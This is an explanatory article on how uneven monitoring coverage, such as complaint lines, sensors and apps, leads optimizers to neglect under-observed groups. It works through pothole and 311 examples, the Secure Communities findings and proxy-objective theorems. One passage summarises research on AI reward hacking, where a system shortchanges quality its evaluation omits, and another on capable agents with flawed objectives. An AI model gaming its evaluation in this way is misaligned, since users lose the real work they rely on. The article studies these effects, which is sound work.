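# How uneven monitoring coverage teaches optimizers to neglect unobserved populations

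## What does it mean for a system to observe some people less than others?

Monitoring coverage is uneven when an organisation's records capture a larger share of some people's problems than of others'. City agencies, police forces, aid organisations and software companies use records such as complaints, sensor readings, patrol logs and user ratings to decide where to spend effort. These records never capture every problem, and an organisation that assumes they do will find little need where records are sparse and may send little help there.

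For example, a housing office looks after the heating in two apartment buildings, and its managers judge it by how many heating complaints it resolves each winter. The office is an *optimizer*, which is a system (an algorithm or an organisation with targets) that chooses actions to raise a measured score. The number of complaints resolved is a *proxy objective* that stands in for what the managers care about, warm apartments. Every heating failure is a *true incident*, whether or not anyone records it. *Coverage* is the share of a population's problems that monitoring of any kind can record.

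Suppose each building has 100 failures over the winter. Tenants in the first building report 60, and tenants in the second report 20. The second building's tenants are a *thinly observed group*, meaning people for whom coverage is low compared with others the system serves. If the office sends one repair visit per complaint, three quarters of the visits go to the first building, even if nobody in the office prefers its tenants.

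### From true incidents to recorded ones

A short identity connects what happens to what ends up in the file. If $N$ true incidents occur and each has probability $p$ of entering the record, the expected number of recorded incidents $R$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = N \times p.$$

For the two buildings, that is 100 × 0.6 = 60 and 100 × 0.2 = 20.

*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual statistical version. Events occur at random with an average count of λ, and each is then recorded with probability $p$, so the recorded count has average μ = λp. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) uses the same two steps and assumes that every occurrence has an equal and independent chance of being reported. In practice the chance varies, since a tenant is more likely to call about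 a dead boiler than a lukewarm radiator, but the identity still holds if $p$ is the average chance. The identity leaves out false and duplicate reports, which raise $R$ without any new problem.

### How problems go unrecorded

Sometimes $p$ is low because there is no instrument. *Identifying air quality monitoring deserts in the United States* (2025) found that 1,848 US counties, 58.8% of the total, had no air monitoring station. More than 50 million people live in them. Rural counties were more likely to lack a station, as were counties with larger shares of minority residents. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains that monitoring agencies concentrate on the communities that pollution affects most and run fewer sites in rural places. That is a defensible choice when instruments are scarce, so the gaps in coverage need not come from neglect.

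Instruments can also be present but unable to report. Smartphones can act as sensors, as they did in moving cars for Boston's pothole app, Street Bump, but they need power and a network. In *Exploring the Biases of Big Data*, Knies (2013) interviewed the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, whose team had tracked tweets during the Queensland floods of 2010 and 2011. Most tweets came from Brisbane, the state capital, but the worst damage and loss of life were in smaller towns and rural areas. The tweets could provide no information about places that had lost power and telecommunications.

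A person with a working phone and a real problem may still stay silent. Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, write the decision down as a small model. A crime victim reports when

$$b - h - \delta p_D D > 0,$$

where $b$ is the benefit of reporting, $h$ is the hassle, and the last term is the expected cost of deportation: $D$ is how bad it would be, $p_D$ the chance that police refer an offender to immigration officials, and $\delta$ scales that chance down for victims. They built the model for crime, but most of it carries over to a cold apartment. Hassle is high for a tenant with no phone or one who doesn't speak the hotline's language. The benefit is close to zero for someone who expects no reply.

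Heating complaints in New York suggest which residents a complaint-based system observes less. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) studied calls to 311, the city's line for non-emergency problems. They trained a model to predict heat and hot water violations from a building's age, boiler, ownership and similar features, then looked for buildings where the model predicted a violation but no tenant had complained. They found 19,317 such buildings, or 13.8% of the sample. The quieter neighbourhoods had more residents with limited English, more unemployment and larger minority populations than neighbourhoods that complained more than the model predicted. The researchers suggest distrust of government agencies, unwillingness to deal with them, and poor internet access as possible reasons, but they did not measure any of these directly.

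The model flagged 13.8% of silent buildings, but city inspectors had issued violations in only 5.14% of buildings over the three heating seasons it learned from. The model may have predicted too many violations, which is common when researchers remove some of the buildings without violations from the training data, as they did here. Or inspectors may have missed violations in buildings where nobody called. The study can't separate these two explanations.

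Fear is the best-measured reason that people don't report harm. In 2008 the US government launched Secure Communities, which sent the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail to immigration authorities. The programme reached counties at different dates, so Gonçalves and colleagues could compare early counties with late ones. They used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks roughly 240,000 people a year whether they were victims of a crime and whether they told the police. After the programme arrived, the share of crimes against Hispanic victims that were reported to police fell by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 30%, from a base of 33%. Non-Hispanic victims reported as often as before. The effect may reach beyond crime. EconoFact's *Can Heightened Immigration Enforcement Increase Crime?* (2025) cites research linking the programme to fewer workplace safety complaints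 and more injuries at workplaces with Hispanic workers.

Victims still make the same calculation. Immigrant women in west Michigan who had suffered domestic abuse told reporters for ProPublica's *If They Call 911 About Domestic Abuse, Will They Be Deported?* (2026) that they had to weigh staying with an abusive partner against the risk of detention, and some were afraid to call at all. ABC13 Houston's *34 calls for service led to HPD contacting federal immigration authorities* (2026) shows that the risk is real, though thirty-four is a small number in a city of more than two million people. But the victim's side of the inequality depends on the risk she perceives, so a few cases can keep many victims from calling. More generally, according to research that *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews, residents' willingness to report depends more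 on whether they think the police are just and legitimate than on whether they think the police are effective.

Even when someone makes a report, it may not be recorded. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes a pattern in Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report. The last two groups both end up with few records, but for different reasons.

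The records described so far depend on an instrument or a caller, but others exist only because staff went to look. A *reported incident* is one that a resident or user reported, and a *discovered incident* is one that the system or its staff found. Discovered incidents are a minority in crime data. According to the same 2024 paper, victims and witnesses account for around 80% of reports and police on the scene for about 6%. Discovered incidents presumably make up a larger share for offences such as drug possession, where no victim is likely to call.

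*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) uses a minimal model of crime discovery, in which one officer covers two regions and visits one of them each day. The officer discovers crime at the visited region's true rate. This generous assumption rules out bias and error by the officer, but the day's patrol still adds no discoveries from the other region, so the people who live there are missing from that day's record.

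### A quiet district, or a silent one?

The housing office has 20 complaints from its second building. That could mean 100 failures with a 20% chance of a report, 40 failures with a 50% chance, or 20 failures that tenants always reported. When only reports are visible, the office can't distinguish a low rate of failures from a low rate of reporting. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) use the established name for this difficulty, the *benchmark problem*, in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*.

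The count alone does not favour one reading over another. Brennan and colleagues point out that λ = μ with $p$ = 1, meaning that every event was reported, fits any set of counts. An optimizer that uses its records without correction therefore assumes full reporting, even though no one has argued for that assumption.

Background information about each place does little to help separate true rates from reporting rates. Brennan and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of 50 observations each, in which one known variable drove the true rate and another drove reporting. Their estimates of the reporting effect varied so much that the 95% interval always included zero. Even with the right model, an analyst could not have told whether the variable raised or lowered reporting. Larger samples would narrow the interval, but real analysts rarely have one variable that affects only the true rate and another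 that affects only reporting.

Even a large number of records may not be enough to identify under-reporting. In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City into 1,058 small regions and looked for regions whose records differed from those of similar regions. They don't call those regions under-reported, because the differences could equally reflect land use, policing practices or actual crime levels. They say that finding the cause would require independent evidence, such as victimisation surveys.

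The same problem arises when people report harm from a product or a decision system. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), a group's share of all reports equals its share of the population multiplied by its reporting rate relative to the average. A group with twice its expected share of complaints may be suffering more harm or may just complain more readily. The paper notes that the group reporting rates needed to tell these apart cannot be estimated directly from the reports. Duplicate reports, inspections or surveys can be used to get around this, and all of them add information beyond a simple count of reports.

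Secure Communities shows how a tally of reported crime can hide a rise in offending. While Hispanic victims were reporting less, crime against them rose by 16%. Gonçalves and colleagues write reported crime as $C = r \cdot O$, the reporting rate times the number of offences, which is the earlier identity in different letters. Because $r$ fell as $O$ rose, reported crime showed no detectable change, although the two point estimates don't cancel exactly and together imply a fall of about 19%. Earlier studies based on police data had found that the programme had no effect on crime. The two changes may also be connected. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that offending rose largely because reporting fell, and the 2026 version of *Community Engagement and Public Safety* calculates that a 10% decline in reporting increases offending by 7.9%. The 2024 draft implied about 5%, so the size of the effect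 is less certain than its direction.

### Random gaps and patterned gaps

Every large set of records has holes, and many do little damage. If the housing office's phone line dropped 40% of calls at random, both buildings would lose complaints in the same proportion and the comparison between them would survive. The identity makes this precise. For two groups A and B, the ratio of expected records is

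$$\frac{N_A}{N_B} \times \frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

When the two probabilities are equal, the second fraction is 1 and the records give the true ratio, apart from noise that shrinks as data accumulate. When they differ, the records give the wrong ratio, and more data makes it more precise without correcting it. Even after a century of winters, the records would still show a three-to-one ratio between the two buildings.

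A fairness check can also miss patterned gaps. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) warns that recorded outcomes can mask disparities when their relationship to true outcomes varies between groups. Suppose the office resolves 90% of complaints in each building. Its records show equal treatment, even though it has fixed 54 out of 100 actual failures in one building and 18 out of 100 in the other.

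Whether a given gap follows income, race or language has to be checked case by case, but the evidence is fairly strong for city complaint lines. Liu and colleagues estimated how quickly people in New York report street tree problems once they exist, and found reporting rates three times higher in downtown Manhattan than in Queens for comparable incidents. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white share of the population. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compared 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million government inspections, leaving out inspections that a complaint had probably triggered. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) summarises the result as showing that higher-income neighbourhoods report problems at systematically higher rates.

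The pattern is weaker or less consistent in crime reporting and air monitoring. An older study tied neighbourhood poverty to a lower intention to report crime, but a later analysis of the national victimisation survey found that effect only among men. *Equity in the Distribution of Regulatory PM2.5 Monitors* (Haskell-Craig, Josey and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance from 82,329 census tracts to the nearest monitor of fine particles and found mostly weak or statistically insignificant links with race. Poorer tracts were nearer to a monitor in cities and farther away in the countryside. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Regulatory Air Quality Monitor Locations* (Kelly, Cova and colleagues, 2024) counted the monitors whose range covered each neighbourhood and found consistent but small racial gaps. A rise in the Hispanic share of residents from 1% to 2.7% was associated with 3% fewer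 ozone monitors. The rural gap appears larger than the racial ones. Kelly and colleagues add that air in unmonitored places may be better or worse than elsewhere, and that nobody can know without measuring it.

### Unseen need and close watching

*Big Data and Its Exclusions* (Lerman, 2013) is about the people large datasets leave out, whereas most legal writing on such datasets has expressed concern for the people in them. Lerman contrasted two invented characters, one of them a white-collar worker in Manhattan whose phone, bank cards, transit pass and social media accounts generate data all day. The other lives in Camden, New Jersey, works part-time for cash, has no phone or computer and pays his bus fare in coins and notes. His absence from the data is a "nonrandom, systemic omission" that follows from poverty, geography or way of life. Enthusiasts for big data, Lerman noted, tend to assume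 instead that errors in a huge dataset are random and cancel out.

Lerman expected two kinds of damage. Businesses might not open shops or design products for people whose preferences they never see, and governments that plan from data might overlook the same people when they distribute services. The essay states the problem clearly but does not measure either kind of damage.

Exclusion from records is a different harm from the one that privacy law usually addresses, and the two can require opposite remedies. The harm depends on what a record leads to. If records bring repair crews, an agency withholds help from people in areas with low coverage because it cannot see their need, and those people want more records. Where records bring police patrols, people may want fewer, because high coverage can lead to stops and arrests for conduct that goes unnoticed in other districts.

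The people a system observes more for one purpose are often the same people it observes less for another. Secure Communities raised immigration detentions by 54%, over 90% of them of Hispanic people, and over the same period crimes against Hispanic victims became less likely to be reported to the police. Authorities were watching the community more closely for suspects while learning about fewer of the crimes against it. A description of a neighbourhood as "well monitored" therefore needs to specify which kind of problem is being monitored.

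This also limits the remedies one can ask for. Lerman proposed a principle of data antisubordination, which would require public bodies to consider, and perhaps offset, the effects of their data use on people who leave little data. He rejected making agencies collect everyone's information in the name of equality. He wrote that gathering data in proportion to race and class would intrude on privacy twice, because it would mean first finding out each person's race and class.

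## Why does optimizing widen a gap that was only in the data?

Uneven records cause damage only when an organisation acts on them, and the amount of damage depends on the rule it uses to turn those records into actions.

Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, with 100 potholes each. Residents report 90 of the potholes in A and 30 of those in B, and the road department can make 80 repairs. If the department knew about every pothole, it would have no reason to favour either district and might make 40 repairs in each.

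A department that sees only reports might divide its repairs in proportion to them. District A then gets 80 × 90/120 = 60 repairs and B gets 20. Both districts started with 100 potholes, but A now has 40 and B has 80. If the department instead sends every crew to the district with the most reports, A gets all 80 repairs and B gets none. If it also subtracts each closed report before dispatching the next crew, the first 60 repairs go to A, which leaves both districts with 30 open reports. The districts then split the last 20 repairs evenly, so A gets 70 in total and B gets 10.

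The gap can also grow from one year to the next. Suppose some of B's residents give up reporting, and the next year B's residents report only 20 of 100 new potholes. Allocating repairs according to reports now gives A about 65 repairs and B about 15. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next.

The drop from 30 reports to 20 is an assumption, and proportional sharing doesn't obviously cause it. Under proportional sharing, the department fixed two thirds of the reported potholes in each district, so a resident of B who judges the city by how it responds to her own reports has no more reason to stop reporting than a resident of A. She would have more reason if she judged the city by the state of her street, or if the department had sent every crew to A and left all of B's reports unanswered.

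### How a target produces the lopsided split

The department can abandon district B without anyone deciding to. Suppose crews patch holes as they come across them, and the department's target counts a repair only when it closes a report. A repair then counts with probability 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B. Splitting 80 repairs evenly gives an expected score of 48, the 60–20 split gives 60, and the 80–0 split gives 72. The department fixes 80 potholes in all three cases, so its score rises only because it moves crews to the district where residents report more.

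The target's shape matters as well as its coverage. Managers might give less credit for each further repair in the same district, perhaps because crews fix the worst holes first. If the $n$-th repair in a district earns credit $n^{-\gamma}$, multiplied by the chance that it closes a report, the highest-scoring split of $a$ repairs in A and $b$ in B satisfies

$$\frac{a}{b} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^{1/\gamma} = 3^{1/\gamma}.$$

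| Credit for the $n$-th repair in a district | Repairs in A | Repairs in B |
|---|---|---|
| the same for every repair ($\gamma = 0$) | 80 | 0 |
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ ($\gamma = 1/2$) | 72 | 8 |
| $1/n$ ($\gamma = 1$) | 60 | 20 |
| $1/n^2$ ($\gamma = 2$) | 51 | 29 |

Optimizing can widen or narrow the gap, depending on how quickly credit falls off. If it falls off slowly, a 3:1 difference in reporting becomes at least a 9:1 difference in repairs. Faster falloff shrinks the difference, though no value of $\gamma$ produces a 40–40 split. Many real targets are plain counts, which belong in the top row.

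### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a well-known theorem in AI safety about what happens when an objective omits something entirely. The paper represents the world as a list of $L$ numbers, called attributes. A person's utility $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so she would like each one to be higher. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and $C$ also increases in every attribute, so raising any of them uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the machine moves the world through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

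Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer wants advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four may sum to at most 100, so their total is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing a proxy made of only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.

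The first theorem says that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its lower bound. Suppose one of them is still above its bound. The machine could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would go up, so the state was not final.

This needn't be bad, since the missing attributes may not matter much. The second theorem shows that it is bad when, for every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and give utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, this condition holds when the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Under this condition,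 for any level $u$, however low, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility to $u$ or below, as long as some missing attribute has a low enough lower bound.

The proof uses the same swap. A state is acceptable if it is possible and gives utility of at least $u$. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can lower a missing attribute and raise a counted one, provided the missing attribute has room to fall. The new state has a higher proxy score than every acceptable state, so a machine that keeps raising the proxy must permanently leave the acceptable states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness a machine can maximize some proxy while utility keeps returning to $u$ or higher.

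### Reading the attributes as people

We can apply this to the two districts by treating the welfare of people in A as one attribute and the welfare of people in B as another. The 80 repairs are the shared resource, and optimizing a proxy that counts only A drives B's welfare to its minimum. This is an interpretation, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one person's preferences and leave the aggregation of several people's preferences to future work. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) lets attributes stand for the well-being of different people, assuming that the problem of comparing their welfare has already been solved. He also compares attributes to parties bargaining over fixed resources, and those missing from the proxy to parties whom nobody represents.

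The theorem's conclusion that harm can grow without limit doesn't carry over easily, because it requires an attribute that can fall very far, and District B can't receive fewer than zero repairs. Neth makes this objection to the theorem in general and adds that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, even though a proxy can clearly do harm when there is a limit to how bad things get.

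He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. Some attribute missing from the proxy must be above its minimum today, and every possible state that puts it at its minimum must be worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves the world worse than it started. Suppose the city's welfare is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so that each additional repair in a district matters less than the last. A 40–40 split is worth 12.6 and an 80–0 split only 8.9, so a city that starts from an even split loses by optimizing for A alone. But a city that starts with idle crews and just five repairs in each district has a total of about 4.5, and moving to 80–0 doubles it. A citywide measure can therefore improve even as B loses its few repairs, as the theorem's first half describes.

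The shared constraint is just as important. If each district has its own crews and budget, cutting repairs in B gains nothing for A, so the department can't make the swap that both proofs rely on. Some improvements don't require a swap either, such as a correction to a digital map, which costs the same however many people use it. B may still miss out on improvements designed for A, but optimizing for A no longer takes anything away from B.

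Real coverage is also rarely zero. The department does see 30 of B's potholes, so its target gives B too little weight rather than none. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. It proves that, if the possible states are bounded, such a proxy can push true value down to a given level if and only if some efficient state has a value that low. A state is efficient if raising one attribute means lowering another. The 80–0 split is efficient because a repair for B would have to come from A, so some weighting of the two districts leads there. The theorem shows that bad weightings exist but doesn't estimate how likely they are, though in the pothole example the reporting rates produce one.

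Changing the proxy over time could help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a designer repeatedly rebuilds the proxy around the attributes where extra resources do the most good, each small step improves the world, provided the machine wastes nothing. If the designer instead pairs the attributes where resources do the most and the least good, and the machine holds all the others fixed, the process reaches the best possible state. Neth replies that the designer must then measure the same things that were too hard to measure in the first place. The department would need to know that an extra repair does more good in B, and its reports suggest the opposite. It could more easily promise B at least as many repairs as last year, because it knows where it sent its crews even though it doesn't know where the potholes are. B's roads could still get worse under that promise.

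In all of these models, a more capable optimizer does more harm. Crews who drove around the city at random would fix about 40 potholes in each district, while a good scheduler would send them to fix 80 in one and none in the other. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of this for far larger harms. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, but a very capable agent with a fixed and flawed objective causes a catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something of value.

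### Paying for what can be counted

Economists had studied the same problem in workers thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill what the tests covered.

In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. Extra effort on one task therefore makes further effort on every other task more burdensome. This key assumption has the same role as the shared constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

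Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze the case of a homeowner who hires a contractor. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor ignores detail. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. With any bonus, the contractor puts all his effort into finishing on time. Without one, he still does some work, because they assume that people take some satisfaction in a job, and he is willing to divide that work as the owner asks.

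This is an argument against the road department paying a repair firm for each closed report. A fixed fee removes the firm's reason to avoid B. But the department can't work out from the fee how many crews B needs, so someone still has to ask for the 40–40 split.

If the tasks help each other, the advice can reverse. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and let $c_{12}$ be the change in the marginal cost of one task when effort on the other rises. When the worker does some of both, the best bonus for the measured task has the same sign as

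$$V_1 - V_2\,\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}},$$

where $c_{22}$, which is positive, is how fast the unmeasured task's own marginal cost rises. If $c_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are complements, and rewarding the measured one also draws effort into the other. Crews who have to cross B to reach A, and can patch holes on the way, might be in this position.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI training. They assume that a system has a fixed budget of effort and that its behaviour depends partly on its evaluation and partly on the designer's true objective. They prove that any aspect of quality outside the evaluation gets no more effort than it ideally would, and usually less. For example, suppose both districts matter equally, only A's repairs enter the evaluation, and returns diminish as in the table's second row. A system that gives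 equal weight to the evaluation and the true objective then splits its effort 64 to 16 in A's favour. The abstract describes this distortion as structural and not a correctable bug, which somewhat overstates the result, because the shortfall shrinks as the evaluation's influence on behaviour falls. Field data are needed to show whether workers and agencies really shift their effort in this way.

### When badly served users leave

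So far the data have stayed put while the optimizer acted on them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model what happens when people respond to bad service by leaving. A company trains a model, such as a speech recognizer, to make the average error across its users as low as possible. Users who get poor results tend to quit, and the company retrains on data from those who remain. If group $k$ has $n_k$ users and suffers an average error $R_k$, then its expected size in the next round is

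$$n_k^{\text{next}} = n_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction who stay and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

In the simplest case, the fraction of group $k$ who stay is $1 - R_k$, where $R_k$ is the group's error rate, and the group settles at a size of $b_k / R_k$, where $b_k$ is its number of newcomers. If two groups have the same number of newcomers but error rates of 5% and 50%, the first ends up ten times as large as the second. A small group also contributes little to the average error, so training the next model puts less weight on fitting it.

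This can happen even when the groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size that a single model could serve about equally well. Chance differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, and training then improved the model for the larger group while making it worse for the smaller one. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell sharply after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 almost none of the data came from that group.

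They also derive a test for when a fair starting point is unstable. Suppose a model must choose a single number for two equal groups whose true values are −1 and +1, with squared error. Choosing 0 is perfectly fair. The test compares how strongly a change in the mix of users alters each group's error with a threshold that is lower when users are quicker to leave. If the fraction who stay is $e^{-R}$, where $R$ is their group's error, the effect is 4 and the threshold is about 3.4, so any small disturbance grows and the chosen number drifts towards one group. The threshold would be higher if users reacted less to errors, so the loop depends on their behaviour as well as on the training method. A similar loop appears in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, where patrols rather than departing users thin out the data.

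The evidence from people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, with different proportions of African-American English and Standard American English. They collected 1,000 responses from paid online workers, who retyped tweets in one dialect or the other, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers then used these answers to simulate users leaving and the model being retrained on those who stayed, because running the full loop would have cost too much. The workers also didn't choose the dialect they typed, so their answers may differ from those of people who write that way every day.

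### Training for the worst case

To break the loop, Hashimoto and colleagues replace the average error with a worst case, an approach called distributionally robust optimization. The company chooses the model with the lowest error under the least favourable reweighting of its data within a set distance of the original. It can set that distance without knowing who belongs to which group, using only a lower bound $\alpha_{\min}$ on the smallest group's share of users. At a distance of $(1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$, the worst-case error is at least as high as the average error of any group above the bound. In practice, training ignores every example whose error is below a threshold and penalizes the square of any excess.

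In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% instead of letting it collapse. In the autocomplete study, the simulated median satisfaction of African-American English users rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while Standard American English users lost slightly on both. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that high-error outliers, or examples planted by an adversary, can look just like a neglected minority. They consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions.

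Later work supports those warnings. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, point out that the "worst-off group" such a method finds may consist mostly of misclassified cases rather than a disadvantaged community. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) similarly argues that data corruptions unrelated to demographic groups can determine the worst case, and then we can infer little about those groups from the guarantee.

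Naming the groups in advance avoids that difficulty. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimize the error of whichever known group did worst. At first this barely helped on two of their three datasets. On one of them, a set of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The networks were large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly, so every group had little training error left to reduce, and the failures appeared only on new examples. When the researchers stopped training early, worst-group accuracy on the photographs reached 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training stopped at the same point. Average accuracy fell by one to three percentage points across the datasets.

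Worst-case training requires a group label for every training and validation example, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such labels are often missing in practice. Sometimes existing records already supply them. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which medical tests they have had. Ordinary training would weight each group by how often doctors ordered that combination of tests, and worst-case training removes that weighting.

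But reweighting can't recover cases that nobody recorded. Hashimoto and colleagues define the worst case so that anything with zero weight in the data keeps zero weight. A speech recognizer may lose little from this if the remaining users speak like those who left, since a few recordings can teach it an accent. A road department loses more, because it needs to know how many potholes there are. Suppose it labels every report by district and divides repairs to maximize the share of reports repaired in the worse-served district. It will fix 60 of the 90 reported potholes in A and 20 of the 30 in B, the same split as dividing repairs in proportion to reports. That leaves 80 potholes in B.

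## Did pothole apps and complaint lines misdirect repairs?

The road department in the pothole example is imaginary, but Boston tried something similar. In July 2012 the city released the official version of Street Bump, an app that used drivers' phones to find rough patches of road. It soon became a standard example of how uneven data could misdirect repairs.

A driver starts the app and leaves the phone in a cup holder or on a mount. When the phone's accelerometer, a sensor that measures sudden movement, registers a jolt above a set threshold, the app sends the location to a server. Picking up the phone to answer a call can also cause a jolt, so the first version relied on other drivers to confirm a pothole by hitting it too, as its designers Carrera, Guerin and Thorp explain in *By the People, for the People* (2013). The city sent inspectors once many users had recorded bumps in the same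 place, according to *Mapping Speed Bumps from Your Mobile* (2014), an article from the Volpe Center, the US transport department's research centre.

Requiring repeated hits before an inspection could widen differences in coverage. Suppose the app registers a pothole on half of the trips across it, and the city inspects after three hits. If app users drive a street ten times, it has about a 95% chance of an inspection. The chance falls to 12.5% with three trips and to zero with two.

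Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford criticised the app in a talk on 28 February 2013. According to CRN's *MIT Professor*, she argued that it would capture data only where many people had smartphones, which were more common in wealthier areas and less common in areas with many elderly residents. If Boston used the data to fix roads, she said, wealthy, young areas might get more attention and areas with older residents less.

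Some later accounts reported this possibility as fact. Gent wrote in *Beware of the gaps in Big Data* that the system had reported a disproportionate number of potholes in wealthier neighbourhoods and that the city had reacted quickly. Reich (2013) was more careful in *Street Bumps, Big Data, and Educational Inequality*. He thought a map on the Street Bump website would support Crawford's concern for anyone who knew where different groups lived in Boston. But a map of recorded bumps reflects both road conditions and the routes app users took, so it can't show which areas the app missed.

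### Who drove with the app

Most of those people worked for the city. Nettler (2012) reported in *A Smooth Process for Detecting Potholes* that Boston's inspectors were already testing Street Bump in early 2012. *App shows jarring role of cast-metal covers in Boston* (Moskowitz, 2012) described a test by 25 municipal employees, whom the city asked to turn the app on whenever they drove. Carrera and colleagues had always meant the app mainly for staff in city vehicles, and saw residents' data as a way for residents to vote on priorities. Even after the public release, they wrote, staff used it more than residents did.

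This weakens Crawford's argument, since coverage depended more on where city employees drove than on which residents owned smartphones. Coverage could still have been uneven, because any street that no city vehicle used would have been missing from the data.

The app did change which problems Boston fixed. Residents mostly complained about potholes, but sunk manhole covers caused four times as many bumps, according to the City of Boston's *Street Bump* page. Moskowitz put the ratio at eight to one, counting all metal lids and grates, while the Volpe Center's figures, 35% of bumps from covers and 8% from potholes, imply a little over four to one. The city worked with the utility companies that own the covers to fix 1,250 of the worst. It offered them access to underground lines in mild winter weather if they repaired a certain number each year.

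No published study appears to have compared Street Bump repairs between neighbourhoods or checked them against the true condition of the roads. The well-known prediction that the app would misdirect repairs has therefore been neither confirmed nor ruled out. Comparing a list of the 1,250 repaired covers by district with an independent survey of all the city's covers would do much to settle the question.

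Phone sensors can also reveal neglected areas if analysts handle the data differently. Currier, Glaeser and Kreindler (2024), in *Infrastructure Inequality*, used the accelerometers in Uber drivers' phones to measure 5.7 million stretches of American road. They estimated how rough each stretch felt on a typical trip at a fixed speed, so a busy street didn't look worse just because more phones had crossed it. Roads were rougher in poorer neighbourhoods and those with more Black residents. The researchers still had to drop any stretch with fewer than 50 recorded trips, which leaves out streets where Uber drivers seldom go.

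In a comparison of 11 large cities, roughness weakly predicted which roads the city would resurface in New York, Denver and Philadelphia, and didn't predict it in the other eight. Cities may have good reasons not to repave the roughest roads first, such as waiting for utility work to finish. But the findings mean that even an accurate map of rough roads might not have changed where crews went.

### Complaints and street condition in Kansas City

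More is known about 311 lines. In *Bias in smart city governance*, Kontokosta and Hong (2021) had an independent measure of street condition, which most studies of complaints lack. City staff in Kansas City, Missouri, had inspected 29,884 stretches of street and scored each from 0 to 100, where 100 is newly paved. The researchers combined these scores with 47,952 complaints about street condition from 2014 to 2017 and a survey with 21,046 responses.

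They divided the city into squares 500 metres wide and calculated how many complaints to expect from each:

$$E_k = u \times \frac{100 - S_k}{100} \times L_k \times H_k.$$

Here $S_k$ is the average street score in square $k$, $L_k$ is the number of miles of street in the square, $H_k$ is its number of land parcels, and $u$ is the citywide average number of complaints per mile per parcel. A square counts as under-reporting if its residents made fewer complaints than expected.

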